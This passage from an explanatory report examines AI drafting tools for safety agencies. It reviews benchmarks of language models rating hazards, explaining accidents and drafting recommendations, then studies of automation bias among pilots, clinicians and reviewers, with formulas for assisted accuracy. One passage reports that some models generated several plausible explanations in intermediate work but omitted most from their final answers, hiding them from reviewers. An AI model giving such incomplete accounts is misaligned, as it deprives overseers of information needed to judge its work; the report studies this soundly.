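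Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. They wrongly assigned QM to 41 per cent of the cases that needed a higher level, compared with 14.9 per cent without written reasoning. Yet the overall accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, rose from 23.7 to 53.3 per cent. This can happen if QM is the correct answer in many cases, because a model that chooses it more often will then be right more often while missing more of the serious hazards. An agency that compared the settings only by overall accuracy could therefore choose the more dangerous one.

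The test covers one malfunction in one industry, and newer models may do better. Still, it supports using models to suggest hazards and leaving the ratings to engineers, as Wu and colleagues also recommend.

### Can they explain an accident?

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can propose explanations before anyone has reached a conclusion. Its benchmark includes 103 safety investigations based on reports from the NTSB and the US Chemical Safety Board. GPT-5.4 removed the conclusions from each report and kept the facts. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses with supporting evidence, and an AI judge compared their answers in pairs. The comparisons also included the official explanations, which GPT-5.4 had extracted from the reports, without labeling them as official.

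In the safety cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with a rating of 1,722, ahead of the official explanations at 1,674 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,668. The weakest model scored 1,262. When the same judge scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5, the official explanations came first with 4.93, and no model scored above 4.71. The AI judge therefore found the best models' hypotheses about as good as the official ones, but which ranked first depended on the scoring method.

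Human experts largely agreed with the judge's overall ranking of the models. But the experts came from biomedicine, finance and social science, so their agreement is little evidence of how an accident investigator would rank the safety answers.

The benchmark also gave the models a considerable advantage, because its facts came from finished reports written by people who already knew what had mattered. In the Potomac case, someone had to think of measuring the vertical gap between the helicopter route and the landing path before the figure could appear in a report. When a model explains the collision from a text that includes this figure, much of the investigation has already been done.

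Some models also produced several plausible explanations in their intermediate work but left most of them out of the final answer. A reviewer who sees only the final answer would not know about the others.

### Can they write a useful recommendation?

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses 110 reports containing 493 recommendations. The reports concern British care homes, American foster care and adoption services, and serious incidents involving children in Britain. They are closer to accident investigation than most writing tests are, but they don't involve engineering calculations.

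The researchers picked out the evidence behind each recommendation and excluded recommendations without a clear link to evidence. They then gave the evidence to three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Command R+ and a small version of Llama 3. Experts in public policy rated 240 of GPT-4o's recommendations. When the model worked without an example, its recommendations scored between 2.79 and 2.86 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence, and between 2.46 and 2.55 for agreement with the human version. The experts thought an agency could put about 60 per cent of them into practice.

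So about 40 per cent of the drafts sounded relevant, but an agency could not readily use them. The experts did not rate the original recommendations in the same way, so what people write may be no better. The models also had an easier task than an official would, because they did not have to find the evidence in a long report or decide whether it called for a recommendation at all.

Edwards and colleagues did not test for fabrication, but they took the high relevance scores as a sign that there was little of it. The scores are weak evidence of this, because a recommendation to retrain staff may be highly relevant to a report and still refer to a training programme that doesn't exist.

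Uddin and colleagues compared AI-drafted recommendations for physical changes to roads with reference answers for 115 intersections, where 312 crashes had killed or seriously injured people. For one intersection, where drivers turning left on a flashing yellow arrow had repeatedly failed to give way, the reference answer included a separate signal phase for left turns. The system proposed an average of 3.91 measures per intersection, of which 3.14 matched the reference. Overall, 82 per cent of the measures it proposed were in the reference answers, and it proposed 85 per cent of the measures those answers contained.

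These results are strong, but the researchers prepared the reference answers themselves, with GPT-5.5 helping to interpret the crash reports. The system could also choose only from measures on its list, so it could not invent a treatment or propose a good one that the list lacked.

### Why agreement with an expert is a weak measure

Several different recommendations can be sound. If the reference answer for the Potomac collision contained only the cockpit display, a draft that proposed moving the helicopter route would score nothing, although moving the route might prevent more collisions. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail, and that these differences in judgement are legitimate. The right severity rating also depends on the setting. An unexpected movement by a robot's arm may be minor in a supervised factory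 but critical in the home of someone with dementia.

Comparing drafts with past accidents has a similar problem. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a system that generates possible aviation accidents. The researchers scored these by their similarity to reported events, and acknowledge that a plausible new accident would score poorly. The reports were also voluntary, so they mostly concern hazards that somebody noticed and survived.

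Agreement with an expert can also make a draft look better than it is. If the expert overlooked a hazard, a draft that omits the same hazard is not marked down for it. Most scores count every item equally, so a draft that finds 19 minor hazards but misses the one that could kill people scores 95 per cent.

Longer drafts can miss fewer measures, but they also include more unnecessary ones. Uddin and colleagues normally told their system roughly how many measures to expect. Without that guidance, it found 93 per cent of the reference measures, up from 85 per cent with it, but only 63 per cent of its proposals were in the reference. The guidance saves reviewers from reading many unnecessary proposals, but it may work badly at a place with unusually many problems. Nine of the test intersections had at least five reference measures, and even with the guidance the system matched five or more at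 only three of them.

None of these tests used Elsa or SimplifAI on real regulatory files, so they can't show how often those tools fabricate a source, misread one or leave out a hazard. The researchers also didn't have one group of experts draft from the full evidence and another judge the human and AI drafts without knowing which was which. Even that comparison would not reveal a hazard that both drafts missed. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before a system enters use that an analysis has found every way the system could cause harm, and some omissions come to light only through an accident years later.

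## Why do trained people accept wrong advice and miss what it leaves out?

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them. Some skip a check because it takes effort, and others make the check but don't take in the result because their attention is elsewhere. Past success can make people less watchful. After seeing a first answer, even careful people can shift their judgement towards it or fail to look for another explanation.

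An agency needs to know which of these is happening, because the remedies differ. Alberdi (2009) argued that the term "over-reliance" reflects a misunderstanding of the causes, and that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of them.

### The founding experiments

Much of the early research came from aviation. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of pilots flying simulated flights in cockpits with electronic displays. At times the automation missed something or gave a false cue, so a pilot who relied on it would overlook a problem (an omission error) or act on wrong information (a commission error). When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. If reviewers also remember evidence that was not there, their honest statements that the evidence supported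 a draft are less reliable.

In a 1999 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in a simpler task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that matches this one, with 80 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges never were.

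Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Does not apply |

Students without the aid noticed almost all six unannounced events, so the events were not hard to see. Students with the aid missed many of them because they stopped looking or looked less often. They still did better over all 100 events, since the aid was usually right.

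On average, the students thought that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They relied on it even though they underrated it, so blind faith does not explain these errors. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation doesn't establish which came first.

A reviewer has a stronger reason than a student to skip the check, because she may need a day to expose a wrong finding, while the student could expose a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge. But the reviewer doesn't have to steer with a joystick while she reads, and she has a professional stake in the answer that a student earning course credit lacks.

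### Saving effort

Checking a draft takes time and helps only if the draft is wrong. A reviewer who expects most drafts to be right will therefore be tempted to skip some checks, probably starting with those that take longest.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which checks people skip. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one that proposed a diagnosis. The students had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked.

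The students with an aid opened more than 90 per cent of the readings they needed. But the most complex faults also required adjusting the system and watching how it responded. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair tended to look at the readings but skip the adjustments.

A reviewer who behaved the same way would confirm that a draft's citations exist and that its numbers match the source, but would not rerun the calculation behind those numbers. Her file would record dozens of completed checks, but most of the errors she missed would be ones that only rerunning the calculation could reveal.

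### Looking without seeing

Some people do all the checking and still accept the wrong answer, so lack of effort can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment, 42 students used a diagnostic aid that gave its first wrong diagnosis late in the session. Eighteen of them followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

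The students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and tested it in a second experiment with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen.

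Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fifth student knew about all the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering the readings.

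Four people are very few to base a theory on, but the first experiment and the pilots' false memories support the same explanation. An agency that logs which documents a reviewer opens can therefore tell that she skipped a source, but not whether she questioned the draft's claim as she read one. Someone who opens a test report to confirm that a pump passed may see the word "passed" and miss the line stating that the test ran at half pressure.

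In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed an attentional account of such errors. It distinguishes complacency, which affects how people monitor an automated process, from automation bias, which affects the decisions they make based on its advice. An inspector would be complacent if he stopped sampling the factories that a model had classed as low-risk. He would show automation bias if he adopted the model's finding about one factory without opening its maintenance log.

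According to the account, complacency and most automation bias arise because people pay less attention to work that the automation seems to have covered. How much less depends on the person, the situation and the system together. A conscientious engineer with six other files on her desk may therefore do worse than a less careful colleague with one.

### Trust that comes from success

If a complacent reviewer skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the shortcut seems justified and she may take a bigger one. Manzey and colleagues describe this as a loop that reinforces itself until the system visibly fails.

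In their simulation, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the failure was quickly visible. A wrong safety finding may cause no visible trouble for years. During that time the reviewer would count it as a success, and her trust in the AI would grow partly because of errors she had missed.

The second experiment tested how experience changes trust. The aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. In the longer sessions, their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly even as their trust returned, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed, against 92 per cent for students who had seen no failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed it, compared with nine of the other 44.

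However, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure did not make significantly more errors than students who had seen five. The experiment therefore suggests that seeing a failure makes people more careful, but gives little evidence that each further success makes them more careless. A few hours in a laboratory may be too short to reveal a habit that would take months to form in an office. If seeing a failure also makes office reviewers more careful, those most likely to miss the tool's errors are the ones who have never caught it making a mistake, perhaps because they have never checked closely enough.

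### Anchoring and the narrowed search

A draft can anchor an inspector's judgment even if he doesn't trust it. An inspector who thinks a draft's "minor" rating is too low may raise it only to "moderate", when he would have chosen "serious" on his own.

For the same reason, a label warning that AI produced the draft may do little to help. Time pressure probably makes anchoring worse. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions when they had less time to decide.

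A draft can also make reviewers less likely to look for other explanations. If a cooling pump fails and the draft attributes the failure to a worn seal, a reviewer may check the seal's maintenance record, find wear, and sign. But most seals on old pumps are worn, so she would find wear even if a voltage surge had destroyed the motor. She would need the electrical log to discover the surge, and the draft gives her no reason to open it.

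This reviewer was careful. She tested the explanation she had, and the evidence was consistent with it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. She needed a second explanation to compare with the first, so reading the draft more slowly would not have helped her.

The experiments above don't show how often this would happen in a real investigation. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment chose from nine known faults, and could use the readings to identify which one had occurred. An accident investigator has no list of possible causes to work through, and may never learn that the draft left out the right one.

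### When errors are rare

Wrong drafts may also be hard to catch simply because they are rare. People searching an image for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this "low-prevalence effect" in visual search in 2005. A likely reason is that people who almost never find a target stop each search sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is there.

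If reviewers respond to text in the same way, a better drafting tool will lower their catch rate. Suppose the share of wrong drafts falls from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, and the catch rate drops from 80 to 50 per cent. Reviewers would then let through one wrong draft in every 200 drafts instead of two in every 100, so the public would still be better off. But an agency that measured the catch rate with the old tool would be wrong to assume that rate still applies.

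Screening baggage differs considerably from reviewing safety findings, though. A screener knows roughly what a weapon looks like and can see the whole image, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one, so the reviewer has to check it against another document. She also reads a few long texts instead of hundreds of similar images, and can go back to a passage that bothers her.

Not all errors in a draft are rare. A 200-page safety analysis may contain a dozen small slips, and correcting them could keep a reviewer alert, but it could also convince her that she is checking well while she misses the one error that matters. In Skitka's experiment, wrong instructions made up only six of 100 events. Every student with the aid saw the same number, so the results can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of having an aid.

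### When the advice is prose

A cockpit alarm signals one thing, which the pilot can often check by looking at an instrument. A draft finding may contain 50 claims, some of which, such as "the operator responded adequately", can't be checked that way. A draft also includes reasons, which help a reviewer who tests them but may leave one who merely follows them feeling that she has done the analysis herself. Beck and colleagues cite one study in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

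Fluency may mislead in a similar way. A colleague's clear, orderly page is some evidence of careful thought, because confused thinking tends to produce confused sentences. A language model can write just as smoothly when it has confused one reactor with another. Readers who have spent decades treating clear writing as a sign of care may not easily stop. This concern is plausible but not well established. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that research on the bias in modern workplaces that use AI is still limited.

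Drafts also tend to do more than alarms, recommending a response as well as identifying the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Wrong information from either aid made the pilots perform worse, especially when the aid recommended a response. But in Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, students were about as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis on its own as one that came with a repair plan. That experiment had only 14 students in each group and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it is unclear whether a full draft is riskier for the reviewer than a finding alone.

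The experiment by Beck and colleagues is closer to checking a document. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States who do small paid tasks online. Each person checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. A sentence above each table gave the emissions for a certain year and category "according to the AI". The researchers had actually prepared these figures by hand, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

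In one study, some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias. It is good evidence that people object less when objecting takes work, but their judgement did not get worse overall. The participants with the extra work accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

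An agency could create the same imbalance without meaning to. If a reviewer can approve a finding with one click but must write a page to reject it, she will probably reject fewer findings, whether or not they are sound.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it more favourably missed more of the wrong figures. Because the researchers could not assign attitudes, some other difference between participants may be responsible, although the pattern remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

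It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This seems to conflict with the lasting effect of an early failure on the engineering students. The reason may be that a warning light showed the students when a repair had not worked, while the people checking emissions had to recognise a wrong figure themselves. Reviewers of safety drafts usually have no such signal either.

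The participants' success in correcting errors depended heavily on the type of error. They corrected 82 per cent of misspelt values, such as those with swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the same table. They corrected only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules on which emissions count. The equivalent in a safety draft would be a genuine figure used for the wrong purpose, such as an operating range presented as a safety limit. Gordian, the nuclear drafting tool, had trouble distinguishing the two.

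Lack of knowledge probably explains much of that 31 per cent. For one table, the suggested figure was correct, but people could see this only if they understood two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent judged it correctly, although anyone who simply deferred to the AI would have accepted it. The researchers had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

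An experienced official should do better on the conceptual errors and may be less prone to automation bias in general. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence for the bias in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias had used online workers with no stake in the result. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the participants' scores were wrong, whereas an official may use a tool that is nearly always right. If rare errors are harder to catch, even the 82 per cent for misspelt values may be too optimistic for such a tool.

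### Writing with the model

In all these tests, people received advice and then judged it. Some officials will instead write alongside a model, accepting some sentences and rewording others. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested.

Careful proofreading would not solve this problem. Suppose an official is writing the preamble to a rule on cockpit displays, and the model keeps suggesting sentences about what the equipment would cost the owners of small aircraft. Every sentence may be true, but by the end she may have written that the cost outweighs the benefit, and come to believe it. When she reviews the text, she will compare it with an opinion the model helped to form, and find that they agree.

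An AI model is unlikely to change a trained reviewer's mind about a measured pressure. It can influence her more on questions the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether a risk is acceptable or whether a company acted soon enough. These are the questions on which an agency most needs her own judgement.

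## How does the quality of the advice change the quality of the decision?

AI advice can make people more accurate on average and still lead them into mistakes they would not have made alone. Whether an agency's decisions improve overall depends on how often the drafts are right and how its reviewers respond to both right and wrong drafts.

### A formula for assisted work

Suppose a reviewer judges a large number of drafts, each of which is either right or wrong. Then

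final accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × w

where a is the share of drafts that are right, c is her accuracy when the draft is right, and w is her catch rate. The first term covers the right drafts that she leaves right, and the second covers the wrong drafts that she corrects. If she strikes out a wrong finding and puts another wrong one in its place, that doesn't count as a catch.

To see whether the drafts help her, we need to compare this result with h, her accuracy on the same files without a draft. She does better with drafts when

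a × c + (1 − a) × w > h

Subtracting w from both sides gives a × (c − w) > h − w. As long as c is larger than w, we can divide by the difference:

a > (h − w) ÷ (c − w)

Suppose a reviewer gets 85 per cent of files right alone, 95 per cent when the draft is right, and 40 per cent when the draft is wrong. The drafts improve her accuracy only if more than about 82 per cent of them (45 ÷ 55) are right. If only 80 per cent are right, her accuracy falls to 84 per cent. A colleague who gets 93 per cent right alone, but responds to drafts in the same way, would need more than 96 per cent of them to be right. The same drafts can therefore help a weak reviewer and make a strong one less accurate, unless the strong reviewer also catches more errors.

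The drafts may also tend to be wrong on difficult files, where the reviewer would have struggled anyway. To measure the harm wrong drafts do, an agency should therefore compare how often she catches the errors with her unaided accuracy on the same files, not her average across all files.

### Why a better tool may help less than expected

Suppose an agency replaces its drafting tool with a more accurate one, and its reviewers trust the new tool so much that the share of wrong drafts they catch falls from 40 to 10 per cent. Their accuracy on correct drafts stays at 95 per cent. These figures are invented.

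| Per 100 drafts | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 90 | 94 |
| Wrong drafts | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Wrong drafts that go out uncorrected | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Right drafts that the reviewer spoils | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Final accuracy | 89.5% | 89.9% |

The developer could truthfully say that the new tool makes 40 per cent fewer errors, but the agency's final accuracy has risen by less than half a percentage point. If the new tool had been right only 93 per cent of the time, 6.3 wrong drafts would have gone out uncorrected, more than before.

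There is some evidence that better AI can reduce people's effort enough to make their decisions worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of different quality to help them judge job applications. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. However, judging job applications is very different from reviewing a reactor, and one experiment can't show how often this happens.

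The catch rate can also fall when reviewers are just as careful as before. Beck and colleagues' participants corrected 82 per cent of misspelt values but only 31 per cent of conceptual errors. Suppose that, of the old tool's ten wrong drafts, six had misspelt values and four had conceptual errors. At those rates, reviewers would catch about 62 per cent of them. If the new tool misspells nothing but makes the same four conceptual errors, the catch rate drops to 31 per cent.

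This second agency is better off, because only 2.8 wrong drafts now go out uncorrected instead of 3.8. But safety could improve by much less than that drop in errors. If a conceptual error does ten times as much harm as a slip, total expected harm falls by only about 4 per cent, because the errors that disappeared were mostly ones that reviewers were already catching and that did little damage. An agency therefore needs to know which kinds of errors get through as well as how many.

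The formula can also be applied to real medical records. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in a Swedish region whom software had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The software misdiagnosed 89 of them. Primary care doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, so their catch rate was at most 60 per cent. Twelve patients then received anti-clotting drugs they should not have had.

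For every hundred diagnoses, the software made nine errors. Doctors failed to correct about four of them, and about one led to the wrong treatment. The last figure matters most to patients, and the software's accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate it. The study looked only at patients in whom the software had found a disorder, so it doesn't show how often the software missed one.

### What wrong advice costs

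*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested good and bad AI advice in the same experiment. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

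University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when its predictions came with explanations. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

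The loss was almost four times the gain, but this doesn't prove that people respond four times as strongly to bad advice, because clinicians who are right 73 per cent of the time can gain at most 27 points but can lose up to 73. The better model also made mistakes, so advice that was always right would probably have helped more.

Still, the two figures give a rough idea of how much bad advice would cancel the benefit. Without explanations, a hospital would lose accuracy overall if more than about one case in five received biased predictions, because 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) is about 20 per cent. This assumes that clinicians would respond the same way whatever the share of biased predictions. In practice, they might check less if biased predictions were rare, and each one would then do more damage.

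Other experiments have found both smaller and larger losses. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on automation bias in nuclear safety reviews, cites an ECG study by Tsai and colleagues in which the computer's interpretations were deliberately inaccurate. The bad advice reduced the accuracy of residents, who are doctors in specialist training, from 57 to 48 per cent.

The loss was much larger in a breast cancer screening study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Ten readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They made omission errors on cancers that the AI failed to mark. Their median sensitivity for those cancers, the share they detected, fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it.

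The size of that drop is uncertain because there were so few readers and the cases were chosen to contain many AI errors. But if it is even roughly right, an agency that tests reviewers only with false statements in drafts will overestimate how well they catch errors. It should also remove true and important findings from some drafts and see whether reviewers notice.

Few trials have tested wrong advice written by a language model, the closest medical equivalent to a wrong AI-drafted recommendation. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians could consult a model on six cases. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions that some of them received for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

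### A right finding can still lead to the wrong action

Most of these studies measure whether people got the diagnosis right. A safety agency also has to decide what to do about a hazard, and wrong advice can affect that decision even when the person deciding has read the evidence correctly.

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, asked 105 residents to read a short case, interpret an ECG and choose a treatment. Some printouts carried a wrong computer interpretation, which made no clear difference to how the residents read the ECG. But 30 per cent of residents who saw the wrong interpretation recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 per cent of those who didn't.

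The experiment used only one ECG, so the result could depend on that case. A much more recent study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found something similar with a language model. Residents read breast images alongside estimates of cancer risk, some of which were wrong. When residents had classified an image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI 19.4 per cent of the time. They paired a wrong classification with the right recommendation in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations.

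One possible reason is that classification follows fixed criteria, while deciding what to do leaves more room for doubt. An engineer might likewise correctly rate the corrosion in a pipe as severe, then accept the draft's proposal to inspect the pipe again in two years, even though she would have ordered a replacement without the draft. If her agency scored only the corrosion rating, it would count her review as correct.

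### Does experience protect people?

In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

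| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three experience groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a manager who saw only those cases would underestimate the value of experience. More experienced groups did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group then gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

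The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and no radiologist rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate in any case. The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent therefore shows how strongly the ratings depended on the suggestion, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy inexperienced radiologists would lose by using an AI system.

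The formula also suggests that a good tool would hide most of the difference between the groups. If the rates in the table held for a tool that was right 95 per cent of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would score about 77 per cent and the very experienced about 80 per cent. An agency could conclude from such a small gap that it no longer needed its senior reviewers, although they would catch more than twice as many of the tool's errors.

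Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers assessed brain scans. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63.3 per cent of the time without the AI and only 23.3 per cent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent. It stayed at 63.3 per cent for very experienced readers, but each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

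An experienced reader of medical scans can probably reject a false alarm about an aneurysm quickly, because the AI's mark shows her where to look and she has seen many similar arteries. Her experience may help less if the AI fails to mark a real aneurysm. Twenty years of experience may also be of limited use to a nuclear safety reviewer if the AI's draft concerns a reactor design that nobody has reviewed before.

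### Smaller errors, worse decisions

Whether advice helps can also depend on how researchers score the answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

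With the AI, the professionals' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a common type of DNA test. Professionals switched to the wrong side after wrong advice 38 times, and to the correct side after right advice only 29 times.

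Both results can be true because the decision depends on which side of a limit the estimate falls. Moving an estimate from 60 to 50 per cent may remove a large error without affecting the decision, while moving it from 27 to 23 per cent changes the decision if the limit lies between those figures. Regulators routinely use such limits. A tool that makes engineers' estimates of pipe wall thickness more accurate on average could still lead them to pass more pipes that are just below the minimum. An agency should therefore look separately at cases close to a limit.

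Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that earlier medical studies found. This rate is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the professional had already been wrong alone. The rate must have been higher among cases where the professional was right alone and then received wrong advice. An agency could easily misread the 7 per cent as the share of wrong drafts that reviewers accept.

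The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and some estimates near 25 per cent would have crossed that threshold without any advice. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice may account for part of the improvement in average error. A group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how much practice contributed.

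There were 19 reversals with a time limit and 19 without, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure. Counting errors alone would have missed this effect of rushing.

### Where assistance has helped

The strongest evidence that AI helps comes from trials far larger than those that measured harm. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method of two radiologists reading each mammogram. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

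The researchers then counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which could include tumours that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so screening with AI found more cancers without missing more. Few studies of AI assistance include a check like this. A safety agency could run a similar one by tracking hazards that emerge after it approves a design.

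In a 685-patient colonoscopy trial, AI prompts raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a type of growth that can turn into cancer from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. These results are consistent with the studies of wrong advice, because if the AI points out many things that doctors would have overlooked and misses relatively few itself, the gains can outweigh a large loss on each miss.

Language models have helped with some decisions too. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) studied physicians assessing a patient with chest pain. Stein reports that help from GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one patient group and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. In a separate 2025 trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on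 decisions about patient care but took longer. Agencies that hope AI will improve quality and save time at once may not get both.

Bokov and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses from 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which combine the results of many studies. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians without one. But the benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design. There was also a substantial risk that studies with disappointing results had never been published, which would inflate the average benefit.

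### Good advice that goes unused

An earlier trial with GPT-4 had a less encouraging result. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and those with access to the model scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources. The difference could easily have been due to chance. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases.

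The physicians had access to much better answers than their own but gained almost nothing. The researchers suggested that some had asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably score higher alone, but that would not help a physician who never asks it the right question.

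Psychologists have a way of measuring how far people move towards advice when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer estimates that a pipe wall is 6 mm thick, the AI estimates 4 mm, and she settles on 5.4 mm. She has moved 0.6 mm across the 2 mm gap between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 30 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found the average weight to be roughly this, although people would generally do better to move about halfway towards the advice.

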